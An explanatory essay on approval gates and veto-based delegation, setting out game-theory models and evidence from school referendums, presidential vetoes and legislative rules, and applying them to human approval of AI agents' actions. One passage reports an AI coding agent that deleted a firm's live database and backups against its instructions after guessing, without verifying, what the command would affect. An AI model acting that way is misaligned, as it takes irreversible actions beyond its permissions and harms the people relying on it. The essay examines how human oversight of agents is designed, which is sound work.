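# Approval Gates and Veto-Based Delegation

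## What an approval gate is and how the theory models it

An approval gate is a rule under which one party proposes an action and the action takes effect only if another party accepts it. For example, suppose a software agent, an AI program that can run commands as well as write text, is working on a company's database. It concludes that nobody needs a table of old customer records and asks an engineer for permission to delete it. She can answer yes, and the agent deletes the table, or no, and the table stays. She can't choose another option, such as deleting half of the table or moving it to cheaper storage.

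Developers can add an approval gate using existing tools. In OpenAI's documentation for agent developers, the model may still decide that an action is necessary, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects it. OpenRouter's *Human-in-the-Loop Tools for the Agent SDK* describes the toolkit's approval setting as "binary yes/no consent" and gives deleting a database as a typical use.

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, has names for the parts of an approval gate. The principal is the party someone else acts for, and has the right to refuse. The agent, human or AI, is better informed and makes the proposal. The reviewer, who is either the principal or someone acting for her, answers the request. The default outcome is what happens after a refusal, which in this case is that the table stays.

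Approval gates are much older than AI. Economists call the arrangement veto-based delegation, and *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) collects examples from government and business. The British parliament has two ways of reviewing delegated legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers from an earlier act. Under the affirmative procedure, Parliament must explicitly approve the rules. Under the negative procedure, they become law unless Parliament disapproves them within 40 days. In American public companies, shareholders vote on the board's proposals for new directors, auditors, mergers and share issues. In 2006, Congress set aside 340 million dollars for a border-entry system but barred the department from spending 160 million of it until the appropriations committees had approved a spending plan. Approval gates are now common in AI agents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security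 as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in production use and found that 15 of them ask users to approve or reject individual operations.

On Mylovanov's account, these cases share a division of labour. The agent knows more and is responsible for making proposals. The principal can reject a proposal but cannot easily draft her own, because she lacks the right, the skill or the time. No payment between them depends on which proposal the agent makes, so she cannot pay the agent to make better ones.

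### The order of moves and the three arrangements

The default outcome is set first, either by the principal or, as with the ratification of a treaty, by existing circumstances. The agent then learns the state, which is the fact that determines which decision is best. In the database case, the state is how much anyone still needs the old records. The agent makes a proposal, and the principal accepts or refuses it. Because of this order, the agent knows what a refusal would lead to when it makes its proposal, and the principal can draw conclusions about the state from the proposal before she answers.

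Mylovanov distinguishes an approval gate from pure advice and full delegation by the set of decisions the principal may substitute for the agent's proposal after hearing it. Under pure advice, the set contains every decision, so the engineer hears that nobody needs the table and then does as she likes. Under full delegation, the set is empty, so she cannot reverse the agent's decision. At an approval gate, the set contains only the default.

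By this test, a written instruction to an agent is not a gate. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, with one call to the firm's cloud provider, Railway. The agent's instructions already prohibited irreversible commands to the code repository unless the user asked for them, according to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026). But the agent held working credentials and, as the founder, Jer Crane, complained, there had been "No confirmation step", so this was full delegation despite the instructions. Railway recovered the data, and Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog that deletions through this channel had previously been immediate and irreversible but can now be reversed for 48 hours. This remedy is closer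 to Parliament's negative procedure than to a confirmation prompt, because the deletion stands unless somebody objects in time.

A strict approval gate requires some commitment, meaning the principal's ability to bind herself in advance to a rule she would later like to break. Here the rule is that she can only accept the proposal or fall back on the default. A yes-or-no prompt does not always bind her in this way. Suppose the engineer refuses the deletion and then moves half the table to an archive by hand. She has used what she learned from the proposal to make a third choice, so the arrangement was closer to pure advice.

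Giving an agent a list of commands it may run without asking is a form of what economists call constrained delegation. The principal promises to let any choice from the list stand, even if the choice reveals something that makes her regret the promise. At an approval gate, she makes no such promise and judges each proposal as it comes.

A principal can gain by giving up the power to correct an agent's proposals, because an agent that expects corrections will distort its proposals in advance, and she then learns less from them. Researchers disagree about whether an approval gate benefits the principal. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that keeping a veto typically lowers the principal's expected payoff unless the conflict of interest is extreme, while Mylovanov proved that, under a condition on preferences, a gate with a well-chosen default can match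 any other arrangement.

### The standard model

Comparisons of this kind need a measure of how well each party does. Most of the literature uses one simple model. The decision is a number, p. The state is a number, written ω (omega), which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal's ideal decision is ω itself. The agent's ideal decision is ω + b, where b is the agent's bias, a positive number that both parties know. Only the agent knows ω. Each party loses the square of the distance between the actual decision and its own ideal:

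principal's loss = (p − ω)²

agent's loss = (p − ω − b)²

Deleting a whole table is all or nothing, so this example uses an agent that proposes what share of the old records to delete. Let ω = 0.4, meaning that 40 per cent of the records are useless, and let b = 0.1. The principal would like to delete 40 per cent and the agent 50 per cent. If they delete 50 per cent, the agent loses nothing and the principal loses 0.1², or 0.01. If they delete 60 per cent, the principal's error doubles and her loss quadruples to 0.04.

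Squared losses simplify the algebra. When the principal is unsure of ω, her expected loss from a decision p is the variance of ω under her beliefs plus (p − m)², where m is her average estimate of ω. Her decision doesn't affect the variance, so under pure advice she chooses m, and at a gate she accepts a proposal if it is at least as close to m as the default is. Given the options, her decision therefore depends only on m, which reflects what she infers about the state from the agent's behaviour.

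### Why a biased agent's advice is coarse

Suppose the agent only gives advice. It can send any message without penalty, and the principal cannot verify what it says. Economists call this cheap talk. If the principal believed exact reports of ω, an agent that had seen 0.4 would report 0.5 and get its own ideal. Knowing this, she would subtract 0.1 from whatever she heard, and the agent would add another 0.1 to make up for it, so the agent cannot credibly report ω exactly.

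Vague reports can be credible even when the agent is biased. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in equilibrium the agent reports only which interval the state lies in. Suppose b = 0.1, so the agent's ideal decision is always 0.1 above the state. There is then an equilibrium with two messages, "low" for states below 0.3 and "high" for states above. The principal chooses the midpoint of the reported interval, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the state is exactly 0.3, the agent's ideal is 0.4, which is 0.25 from either decision, so it is indifferent between the messages. It prefers "low" in any lower state and "high" in any higher one. The agent would still like to exaggerate slightly, but its only way to do so is to send "high" when the state is below 0.3, and that would move the decision further from its ideal than "low" would.

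How much the agent can convey depends on its bias, b. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) shows that in the uniform and quadratic case, each interval must be wider than the one below it by 4b. With b = 0.1, the two intervals have widths 0.3 and 0.7. A third does not fit, because three intervals would need a total width of more than 1.2. With b = 0.05, three intervals fit. Once b reaches 0.25, the agent can convey nothing. Advice is vaguest at the end towards which the agent leans, so the principal learns least when the agent wants to delete the most.

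The theorem still holds, although Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and gave a correct proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*.

The problem is worse when the agent wants approval in every state. Wolitzky lists this among the games in which no equilibrium is informative, because if some wording made approval more likely, the agent would use it every time and it would no longer convey any information. Many approval requests come with explanatory text. If the agent cares only about approval and the reviewer cannot check that text, the theory implies that she has no reason to learn anything from it. The proposal itself differs from the explanation because acceptance puts it into effect, so an agent that asks for too much risks a refusal, which would leave it with the default.

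### What counts as an equilibrium

The examples above use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the solution concept this literature relies on. It has three requirements. In every state, the agent must choose the proposal or message that is best for it, given how the principal will respond. The principal must choose the response that is best for her, given what she believes about the state at that point. And her beliefs must follow from the agent's strategy by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, wherever the rule applies. In the two-message example, she infers from "high" that the state lies between 0.3 and 1, and she chooses the average of that range, 0.65.

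Because of the qualification at the end of the third requirement, the same gate can have several equilibria. Suppose that in equilibrium the agent never proposes to delete more than 90 per cent of the records, and one day it proposes 95. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the principal should believe after an event she gave zero probability, so the definition allows her any belief. If she takes the request as a sign of overreach, refusing is rational, and the prospect of refusal keeps the agent from asking. If she takes it as a sign that nearly all the records really are useless, accepting may be rational, and then the agent has reason to ask more often. Mylovanov considers this multiplicity a real drawback, but he points out that parties can settle on one equilibrium by writing down their expectations, as NASA and Congress have done over how the agency should carry out the law that funds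 it.

### Where AI agents fit loosely

The model assumes that the bias is a fixed number that both sides know, and of its assumptions this one fits AI agents least well. Wang and colleagues name three things that misdirect such agents: prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads; hallucination, in which the agent presents false content as fact; and misconfiguration. None of these looks much like a constant b. Prompt injection comes closest, but the bias then reflects the attacker's interest and may be present in one request and absent from the next. A principal can allow for a bias she knows, such as an agent always asking for 10 per cent too much, but not for one of unknown size and direction.

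Plain error departs further from the model, which assumes that the agent knows the state. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote, in a text reprinted by Business Today, that it had "guessed" that the command would affect only the staging volume, a storage area for testing, and had not verified this. A language model's account of its own past action is weak evidence of what caused it. But if this account is roughly right, the agent had no rival interest. It was wrong about the state, ω, and a perfectly aligned agent (b = 0) could have made the same request.

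The reviewer's side of the model is idealised too. The principal does not know ω, but she understands perfectly what p would do. If Railway had asked someone at PocketOS to approve deleting what the agent described as a staging volume, that person might well have said yes. One of the things Crane found missing was a warning that the volume contained production data. Unlike a bare yes-or-no question, such a warning would have given the reviewer a fact that the agent had apparently not checked.

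The standard model also assumes that reading a proposal takes the principal no time or effort. Wang and colleagues report that a single coding task can trigger dozens of approval prompts, one for each file change or command, and that users turn into "OK-button machines". A reviewer who approves every request without reading it has replaced the approval gate with full delegation, even though the prompts keep appearing.

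## Predicting what the agent will propose

Suppose the principal reads every proposal, knows exactly what she wants and refuses anything she likes less than the default. If the agent knows this, three numbers are enough to predict its proposal: her ideal, its own ideal and the default. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out the prediction for local votes on public spending.

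In many American school districts, the superintendent puts one budget to the voters with no competing proposal, and if they reject it, the law determines what the schools get instead. Economists had usually assumed that majority rule gives a town the level of spending its median voter wants (as many people want more as want less). That argument relies on competition, because a candidate who offers too much can lose to a rival who offers something closer to the middle. Romer and Rosenthal call a proposer in the superintendent's position an agenda setter, and they assume that agenda setters want as much spending as possible. The motive need not be selfish, since a superintendent may sincerely believe that the town needs more schooling than it wants to pay for.

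### One agenda setter and one approver

In the simplest case, there is a single approver whose ideal level of spending is m, and the default q is below m. She cares only about how far the outcome is from m, in either direction. She therefore accepts anything from q up to 2m − q, which is as far above her ideal as the default is below it. The agenda setter wants the largest figure she will accept, so it proposes 2m − q. She is indifferent between that proposal and the default, and by assumption she accepts it.

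With m = 50, the results are:

| Default | What she accepts | Outcome | Distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 30 | 30 to 70 | 70 | 20 |
| 50 | only 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 30 |

When the default is below 50, lowering it by one unit raises spending by one unit. With a default of 0, she approves twice what she wants and is no better off than if she had refused. In the last row, the default is above her ideal. She would accept a cut, but the agenda setter has no reason to propose one, so spending stays at 80.

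Most agents do not want an unlimited amount. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, a review of the literature that followed, give the proposer an ideal point of its own. The proposer offers that point if the approver will accept it, and otherwise offers the nearest point she will accept. In the standard model's notation, if the agent's ideal is b above the principal's, the outcome for a default below m is the smaller of m + b and 2m − q. If m is 50, an agent that wants 60 gets 60 at every default from 0 to 40. A default between 40 and 50 restrains the agent, so a default of 45 produces 55. A bad default is therefore dangerous mainly when the agent's bias is large.

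A veto also lets the principal hold the agent's proposal down but not push it up. If the agent wants 40 and the default is 0, it proposes 40, and a principal who would have liked 50 accepts because refusing would leave her with nothing. Cameron and McCarty cite a study of federal appropriations by Kiewiet and McCubbins, who found that the president's veto gave him strong power when he wanted to cut budgets and much less when he wanted to raise them.

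In this model, the agent never makes a proposal that it expects to fail, so the approver never refuses one. As Cameron and McCarty point out, this means you can't tell from the number of vetoes how much power the veto gives. With a default of 30, the approver holds an agenda setter to 70 without refusing once. An approval log with no refusals could equally come from a gate that restrains the agent a good deal or from a reviewer who clicks yes without reading.

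The prediction that she accepts an offer barely better than the default may be too strong. In laboratory experiments with the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers ask for less than the theory predicts, and responders sometimes reject low offers that would leave them better off. But the ultimatum game has no default that an experimenter could vary, and Cameron and McCarty knew of little or no experimental work on veto games themselves.

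### Why requiring approval for everything can backfire

Romer and Rosenthal found that voters can be worse off when officials need approval for all spending than when they can spend some money without asking. Suppose voters want to spend 50 on schools. If the agenda setter needs approval for all spending, refusing its proposal means having no schools at all, so it can get voters to approve 100. If the law instead lets it spend 30 without asking, refusal leaves voters with 30, and the most they will approve is 70. Even an allowance of 80, well above what voters want, leaves them closer to their ideal than the 100 they would approve with no allowance.

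The result depends on how much the agenda setter wants. If it wanted just 60, it would propose 60 under the strict rule, and only an allowance between 40 and 60 could improve on that.

With many voters, the agenda setter looks for the largest figure that half of them will accept. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge and needs two of three voters to approve. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the new one they will approve. In a cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge would not depend on the condition of the old one, provided a new one was worth building. If the old bridge is bad enough, the majority approves a design so costly that all three voters would have preferred a cheaper one. The decisive voter also changes with the condition of the old bridge, so knowing what the median voter wants is not always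 enough to predict the proposal.

Romer and Rosenthal applied the argument, more speculatively, to zero-base budgeting. A bill before Congress in 1976 would have required it to review federal programmes from a base of zero at least every five years, to eliminate those that had outlived their purpose. They argued that a default of zero could strengthen agencies whose programmes a majority would never vote to end, particularly if overworked committees stopped examining the agencies' requests closely. For those programmes, a default above zero would control spending better.

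### School budgets in Oregon

Testing the model requires defaults that differ from place to place for reasons unconnected with current budgets. Oregon had them. A school district there could raise a certain sum each year without a vote, and needed a referendum for anything more. Romer and Rosenthal give the sum, slightly simplified, as

default in year t = base × 1.06^(t − 1916)

where the base depends on what the district spent in 1916. By 1971 the formula had multiplied the base about 25 times, but many districts had a base of zero and therefore still had a default of zero. If competition gives the median voter what he wants, these differences should not affect spending. If an agenda setter controls the ballot, districts with a low base should spend more than otherwise similar districts with a high one.

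The follow-up, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979), extended the theory to uncertain turnout and repeated referendums. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) then tested the theory statistically on 111 Oregon school districts that voted in 1971 on budgets for the coming school year. The analysis allowed for differences in family income, the local cost of school taxes and the number of pupils per household. It estimated that a district needed about 211 dollars per pupil to keep its schools open. Districts whose default budget was just below that level proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than districts just above it. The average proposal was 957 dollars per pupil. The threat of closure was real, because failed votes in some districts had closed the schools for months.

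The data fit the formula 2m − q less well above the threshold, where proposals rose slightly with the default instead of falling. Ladha and colleagues had noted that this effect could go either way when turnout is uncertain. Districts that spent heavily in 1916 may also have still valued schooling more in 1971, which would hide some of the effect of their higher defaults. The study therefore supports only the narrower claim that voters pay more when refusal would shut the schools.

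Voters also underestimated their default. They voted as if state aid, which averaged 229 dollars per pupil, did not exist, although a district would still have had it after a refusal. If they had counted the aid, nearly every district in the sample would have been above the closure threshold. An agenda setter can therefore benefit when voters believe the default is worse than it is.

*Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, a separate study of Oregon referendums between 1981 and 1986, also found that large districts used low defaults and implied threats of closure to obtain more spending than voters wanted. Ladha and colleagues found that a dollar of state aid added a dollar to spending, but in this later study large districts used aid to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar.

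A later change in Oregon law allowed a better test, because it raised defaults in districts whose histories stayed the same. Before 1987, the default was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending in dollars, whatever the voters decided. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited the agenda setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default.

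In the model, such a safety net prevents further increases more reliably than it reverses past ones. Suppose voters want to spend 50, but a low default has already brought spending to 100. Guaranteeing last year's budget makes 100 the new default, and spending stays there because voters will reject anything higher and the agenda setter has no reason to propose anything lower. Since the guarantee is in dollars, only inflation reduces the budget in real terms.

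### When the agent does not know what the principal will accept

Voters rejected the first budget in 42 of the 111 districts. Of those, 25 passed a budget on the second attempt, 13 on the third and four on the fourth. Rejections cannot happen when the agenda setter knows exactly what voters will accept, so the model has to allow for uncertainty.

Uncertainty about turnout was probably part of the explanation in Oregon. After the first defeat, 16 of the 42 districts put the same figure to the voters again and three asked for slightly more. Ladha and colleagues suggest that superintendents expected more supporters to vote once closure became a serious possibility. With a single approver, turnout doesn't matter, but the agent may still be unsure of the approver's ideal.

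Suppose the default is 0 and the agent believes the principal's ideal is either 25 or 50. If the agent proposes 50, she accepts in both cases. If it proposes 100, she accepts only if her ideal is 50. An agent that values each extra unit equally will propose 100 whenever it thinks the lower ideal is less than 50% likely. Cameron and McCarty conclude from a two-type model of this kind that vetoes are more likely the further apart the two sides' ideals are expected to be. An agent that wanted only 40 would have no reason to risk a veto, because the principal would accept 40 in either case.

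The same trade-off appears when her ideal could be anything in a range. Let the default be 0 and let m be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent's ideal is 1, and its gain from an accepted proposal x, compared with the default, is 1 − (1 − x)². The principal accepts x if her ideal is at least x/2, which has probability 1 − x/2. The agent's expected gain is therefore

(1 − x/2) × (1 − (1 − x)²) = x(2 − x)²/2

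This expression reaches its maximum at x = 2/3, where it equals 16/27, or about 0.593. The principal refuses if her ideal is below 1/3, so one proposal in three fails. If the agent asked for its own ideal of 1, she would refuse half the time and its expected gain would fall to 0.5. If it asked for 1/3, she would refuse one time in six, but its expected gain would fall to 0.463. The agent accepts a substantial risk of refusal because avoiding it would mean asking for very little.

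An agent that knew m would propose 2m, or 1 if m was above one half, and the principal would never refuse. The agent's average gain would be 0.833. Uncertainty thus reduces the agent's average gain considerably, and the principal receives a small part of what it loses. Her average gain over the default, measured by the reduction in her squared loss, is 0.296 when the agent is guessing and 0.25 when it knows her ideal.

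A principal with an ideal of 0.3 refuses 2/3 and ends up with 0, although both sides would have preferred 0.5. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2019) analyses the general case and finds the same inefficiency whenever the proposer may make only one offer, which is why the proposer often does better by offering a menu of several.

In this example, the principal has nothing to learn from the proposal. The calculation changes when the agent knows the state better than she does.

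### What the principal gains by speaking first

If refusals come from the agent's ignorance of the principal's ideal, she could announce it, but she has a reason to understate it. If her ideal is 0.4 and she says so, an agent that believes her proposes 0.8, which is no better for her than the default. If she claims an ideal of 0.2, it proposes 0.4, which is what she wants. Her exact announcements are therefore no more credible than a biased agent's exact reports of the state.

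Here too, a vaguer message can be credible. Matthews (1989), in *Veto Threats*, added a round of cheap talk by the approver before the proposal and proved that only two kinds of equilibrium exist. In one kind, her words have no effect on the proposal. In the other, she conveys one of two messages. After a go-ahead, the agent proposes its own ideal, and after a veto threat, it proposes a compromise.

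In the uniform example, let c be the compromise. A principal who gives the go-ahead gets 1 and a principal who threatens gets c, so she threatens if her ideal is closer to c than to 1. The dividing line is t = (1 + c)/2. After a threat, the agent knows that m lies between 0 and t, and it chooses c to maximise (t − c/2)(2c − c²). Setting the derivative to zero and substituting for t gives

c² − 4c + 2 = 0

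so c = 2 − √2, or about 0.586, and t is about 0.793. The principal threatens whenever her ideal is below 0.793, and the agent then asks for 0.586 instead of the 0.667 it would have proposed had she said nothing.

Both sides gain on average. The chance of a refusal falls from 33 to 29 per cent, the agent's expected gain rises from 0.593 to 0.621, and the principal's rises from 0.296 to 0.311. But a principal whose ideal lies between about 0.63 and 0.83 would have been slightly better off with the single offer of 2/3.

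Some threats are bluffs. A principal with an ideal of 0.7 would accept 1 over 0, but she threatens to refuse it because she prefers the compromise of 0.586. The bluff works because a principal with an ideal of 0.4, who really would refuse 1, sends the same message. Matthews notes, with some irony, that only the compromise is ever refused. A principal who gives the go-ahead accepts the agent's ideal, while one with an ideal below about 0.29 threatens and then refuses even the compromise.

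*Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann, 2000) compared the model with the record of American presidents from 1945 to 1992. The data cover all 162 vetoed bills that met the study's criteria and a sample of 281 signed bills. Presidents had threatened to veto 106 of these 443 bills. Congress gave way completely on ten of the 106, made some concession on 63 and made none on 33. Presidents signed all ten bills with complete concessions and vetoed all 33 with none.

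The researchers also tested a rival theory, in which a threat works because breaking it in public would hurt the president. On that theory, a president who has threatened a veto should not sign a bill that meets only some of his objections. After correcting for the large share of vetoed bills in their data, the researchers estimated that presidents signed 53 per cent of threatened bills with only some of their objections met. This result better fits Matthews's account, in which a threat conveys information about what the president wants but does not bind him.

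The 33 threats that brought no concession fit neither theory, although many of those bills had enough support in Congress to override a veto or come close to it. Presidents also vetoed 93 of the 162 bills without any recorded threat. These vetoes do not fit Matthews's informative equilibrium, in which a president who makes no threat accepts what Congress sends him. Cameron and colleagues assign these cases to the other kind of equilibrium, in which what the president says has no effect. Because that equilibrium always exists, unthreatened vetoes could not count as evidence against the model, however many there were.

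## Choosing between advice, an approval gate and full delegation

School voters and presidents with a veto know what they want, and the agent has to guess it. In other settings, the agent knows the state of the world and the principal has to infer it from what the agent says or proposes. The principal may then do better without an approval gate, either by treating the agent's report as advice and deciding for herself or by letting the agent decide.

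### One request under three arrangements

Suppose a software agent has to rent computing capacity for a job. The state ω is the amount the job needs, in thousands of dollars, and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent always wants to spend 0.1 more than the job needs, as a safety margin. If the principal refuses the request, the agent rents nothing, so the default is 0. As in the standard model, each side's loss is the square of the difference between actual spending and its ideal.

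Under pure advice, an agent with this bias can credibly report only whether the need is below or above 0.3, so the principal spends 0.15 if it is below and 0.65 if it is above. Her expected loss within an interval of width w is w²/12, and the chance of being in that interval is w, so her overall expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.0308. With no adviser, she would spend 0.5 and her expected loss would be 0.0833.

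Under full delegation, the agent spends ω + 0.1, so she loses 0.1², or 0.0100, in every state. She prefers this to advice because always overspending by 0.1 gives her a smaller expected loss than decisions that are right on average but can miss by as much as 0.35.

At an approval gate, it is not an equilibrium for the agent to always propose ω + 0.1 and the principal to refuse only when the job needs almost nothing. If the agent behaved that way, she could subtract 0.1 from any proposal and learn the state. She would then refuse every request below 0.2, because the job would need less than 0.1 and renting nothing would miss that need by less than the 0.1 overspend. An agent that knows the job needs 0.05 would therefore ask for 0.2 instead of its ideal of 0.15, to look like an agent whose job needs 0.1. But if the agent asks for 0.2 whenever the need is anywhere from 0 to 0.1, the average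 need behind the request is only 0.05, and she refuses that too.

She accepts 0.2 only if the average need among cases where the agent requests it is at least 0.1, so the agent has to request 0.2 for every need from 0 to 0.2. When the need is 0.2, the agent would like to spend 0.3. If it could get 0.3 approved, it would stop asking for 0.2 at some needs below 0.2, and the average need for that request would fall below 0.1. The next request she accepts is therefore 0.4, which is as far above the agent's ideal of 0.3 as 0.2 is below it. The agent asks for 0.4 when the need is between 0.2 and 0.3. When the need is higher, its ideal is at least 0.4, and it can ask for exactly what it wants.

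| Need | Request at the gate | Her loss at the gate | Her loss under full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0023 | 0.0010 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.0010 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0023 | 0.0010 |
| 0.3 to 1 | ω + 0.1 | 0.0070 | 0.0070 |
| All | | 0.0120 | 0.0100 |

Each loss in the table is weighted by the chance of a need in that range, and the entries are rounded. The principal accepts every request in the table, but the gate still changes what the agent asks for in three states out of ten, because the agent avoids requests that she would refuse. The change brings spending closer to what she wants only for needs between 0.1 and 0.2. A job that needs 0.05 gets 0.2 with the gate, although the agent would have spent 0.15 without it.

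For any bias b up to one third, the principal's loss in this equilibrium is b² + 2b³, compared with b² under full delegation. The gate is much better than advice here but slightly worse than letting the agent decide.

*Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation* (Lubensky and Schmidbauer, 2016) describes the same distortion in medicine. A doctor earns more by treating more, and the patient can refuse the treatment but cannot prescribe another. The doctor therefore misstates the diagnosis to avoid a refusal. The patient suffers from both overtreatment and lost information. The lost information can do more harm, and studies that measure only how much treatment doctors give will miss this harm. In this model, insurance helps both sides because it lowers the patient's cost of treatment. The patient then wants something closer to what the doctor recommends, so the doctor has less reason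 to misstate the diagnosis.

### Why a legislature might give up the right to amend

The first informational argument for approval gates came from the study of Congress, and it compared them only with advice. Under an open rule, legislators may amend a committee's bill freely, so the bill is in effect advice. Under a closed rule, they can only pass it or keep the status quo. The US House of Representatives decides its own procedures by majority vote. From the 1880s it increasingly adopted special orders for particular bills, and some of these orders barred all amendments. In *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) asked why a majority would limit its own power this way.

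They argue that a closed rule gives the committee more reason to study the subject and makes its bills more informative. In their model, the committee can put effort into learning the state, and the full house can see whether it has done so but not what it found. Under an open rule, the house uses whatever it learns to get its preferred policy on average. The committee does all the research but gains only from reduced uncertainty. Under a closed rule, the committee can often get its ideal policy, so it gains more from research.

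The effect is large when b = 0.1 and the default is 0.5, the policy the house would choose if it knew nothing. Gilligan and Krehbiel's formula for the house's loss under a closed rule, b² + (4b)³/12, gives 0.0153, compared with a loss of 0.0308 under an open rule. Before subtracting the effort of research, the committee gains 0.0525 from doing it under an open rule and 0.0880 under a closed one. If that effort lowers its payoff by 0.07, the committee does the research only under a closed rule, and the house's loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0153.

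A closed rule stops being worthwhile when the committee is too biased. On the same assumptions, the house prefers the closed rule when the bias is below about 0.157, unless research costs so much that the committee never does it, in which case the two rules are equally good. Between 0.157 and about 0.20, the house is better off with a closed rule only if the committee would otherwise remain ignorant. Above 0.20, the house loses more from the committee's bias under a closed rule than it gains from the committee's information.

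Some evidence from the House fits this pattern. *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012) used roll-call votes to estimate how far each bill's sponsor stood from the House as a whole, and found that bills from sponsors further from the House were less likely to come to the floor under a closed rule. This is a correlation, and leaders may choose closed rules for other reasons, such as saving time or protecting a party's bill.

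Gilligan and Krehbiel did not compare the closed rule with full delegation. In the example, the house's loss under delegation would be 0.0100, smaller than under either rule, but the house would have to let committees make law without a vote.

### The dispute over committees with opposed members

In *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001), Krishna and Morgan objected that these conclusions depended on which equilibrium Gilligan and Krehbiel had chosen. With a single committee, choosing a different equilibrium changes the size of the benefit, but the closed rule is still better when the bias is small. For example, if b = 0.1 and the default is 0.5, in one equilibrium the committee groups the states near the default more finely, and the house's loss is 0.0113 instead of 0.0153.

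The disagreement is more serious when a committee has two informed members, one who wants more than the house does and one who wants less by the same amount. Gilligan and Krehbiel analysed this case in a second paper in 1989. Each member tells the house what the state is. In equilibrium the two reports never conflict, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine how the house should respond if they do.

Gilligan and Krehbiel assumed that the house learns nothing from conflicting reports and falls back on 0.5. This threat keeps both members honest when the state is far from 0.5, but near 0.5 the house learns nothing. Krishna and Morgan instead let the house's response depend on exactly what the two members said. They constructed responses under which neither member can gain by lying, so under an open rule the house learns the state exactly for any bias up to 0.25.

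Under a closed rule, one member makes the proposal and the other can only comment on it. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, worked out the house's expected loss in each case:

| | Open rule, b = 0.1 | Closed rule, b = 0.1 | Open rule, b = 0.2 | Closed rule, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilligan and Krehbiel | 0.0053 | 0.0073 | 0.0427 | 0.0187 |
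| Krishna and Morgan | 0 | 0.0013 | 0 | 0.0107 |

Krishna and Morgan's analysis implies that a house that hears from both sides should always keep the right to amend, whereas Gilligan and Krehbiel's implies that it should give up that right when the members are strongly biased. Krehbiel's reply, published the same year, questioned whether legislators would behave as Krishna and Morgan's equilibria require.

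Battaglini and colleagues tested this in a laboratory at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In the main experiment, 320 students played 30 rounds each and earned money from three of them, picked at random. The state was a number from 0 to 100, and the bias was either 10 or 20. At each level of bias, some groups had two informed members and an open rule, some had two informed members and a closed rule, and some had one informed member and an open rule. A computer showed the state to the informed members, and the student playing the legislature chose a policy after seeing their messages.

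The students playing the legislature learned something about the state from biased advisers, but not its exact value. Under the open rule with two advisers, a one-point rise in the state raised the chosen policy by 0.85 points when the bias was 10 and by 0.60 when it was 20. In Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium, the policy would rise by a full point in both cases. Larger biases also lowered the legislature's earnings under both rules, as Gilligan and Krehbiel had predicted.

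The students often reacted to conflicting advice by ignoring it. When the bias was 20, they chose a policy within half a point of 50 in 10.7 per cent of rounds, although the state fell in that range in only 0.5 per cent. With one adviser, they tended to follow the recommendation, which kept them from large mistakes. As a result, adding a second adviser with the opposite bias did not significantly raise the legislature's earnings at either level of bias. Having a second AI system criticise an agent's proposals might likewise help less than expected.

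The experiment did not find that the closed rule led to better-informed decisions. The legislature earned more under the open rule, at least when biases were small, because the closed rule let the proposer pull policy towards its own ideal. But every closed-rule group had a second member who could comment, and no group used full delegation. The results are therefore better evidence of how people handle conflicting advice than of how a gate works with a single agent.

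### Whether keeping a veto helps

Dessein's comparison of an approval gate with full delegation depends on the size of the bias and on the default. As Mylovanov restates it for states spread evenly between 0 and 1, full delegation is strictly better for the principal if

b ≤ (1 − default)/3

If the agent's bias is above the threshold for full delegation, the gate is better as long as the principal is not too risk-averse, meaning that she doesn't mind a few large errors far more than many small ones. With a default of 0, the threshold is one third, so she should let an agent with a bias of 0.1, which is well below it, decide. With a default of 0.8, the threshold falls to about 0.067, and the result no longer supports full delegation to the same agent.

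The equilibrium in the table above helps explain the threshold. The agent distorts its requests when the need is between the default and 3b above it. When the bias reaches the threshold, this range extends to the highest possible need, so the agent never simply asks for what it wants in any state above the default.

Dessein compared delegation with Krishna and Morgan's gate equilibrium, the most informative then known, but a more informative one could still have existed. Lubensky and Schmidbauer found a procedure that constructs every equilibrium of the gate by choosing the groups of states one after another and checking at each step that the principal would accept the request. They proved that no equilibrium is more informative than Krishna and Morgan's in the setting Dessein used. The published version, *Equilibrium informativeness in veto games* (2018), presents this as strengthening Dessein's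 result.

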